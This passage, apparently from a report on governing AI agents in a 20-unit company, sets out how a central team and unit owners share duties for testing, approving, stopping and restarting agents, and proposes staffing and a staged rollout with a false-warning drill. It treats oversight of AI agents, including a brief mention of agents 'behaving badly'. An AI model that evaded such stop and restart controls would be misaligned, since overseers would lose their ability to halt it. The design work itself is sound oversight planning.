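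| Testing | Tests every agent for data leaks | Write test cases and judge the answers | Leaks look alike everywhere, but wrong answers don't |
| Approval | Decides on high-risk systems | Decide on the rest | Central reviewers have limited time |
| Stopping a system | On-call staff can stop any system | The owner can stop their own | A delay may hurt other units |
| Restarting it | Must agree | Must agree | Either may know that the danger remains |
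| Incidents | Sends warnings to affected owners and chases replies | Report within a day and make repairs | Only the center sees all the reports |
| Model updates | Moves one low-risk unit first | Report problems | A faulty update could hit all 20 units |
| Local law | Keeps a common minimum | Add what their own laws require | The lender faces rules that a warehouse doesn't |

The decision to restart a system is the most likely to cause arguments, because a unit may lose money while it waits for the center to decide. The company could give the center two working days to answer and send the dispute to the chief executive after that. In the meantime, the system should stay off if it can affect other units. If it can't, the company could reasonably let the unit's own manager take the risk of restarting it.

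The arrangement needs a modest number of people. Using the earlier figures, reviews would take 490 hours a year. Random checks would raise the total to 890 hours, about half of one person's time. Keeping someone with the authority to stop a system on duty around the clock takes more staff, at least five people working 40 hours a week. Most companies of this size would probably add the task to their security team's existing shifts and train that team to recognize an AI agent behaving badly.

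The center will make mistakes too. If its permission limits are too tight, staff may copy files into a folder that the agent can read, which defeats the purpose of the limits. Units therefore need a quick way to ask for an exception.

To test whether the division works, the company could introduce it in ten randomly chosen units first and in the other ten six months later. Before the second group joins, the company could file a realistic but false warning that systems in all 20 units share a weakness, then measure how long each owner takes to restrict the system. It should tell staff beforehand to expect such drills, and have someone ready to stop the drill if an owner is about to shut down something customers depend on.
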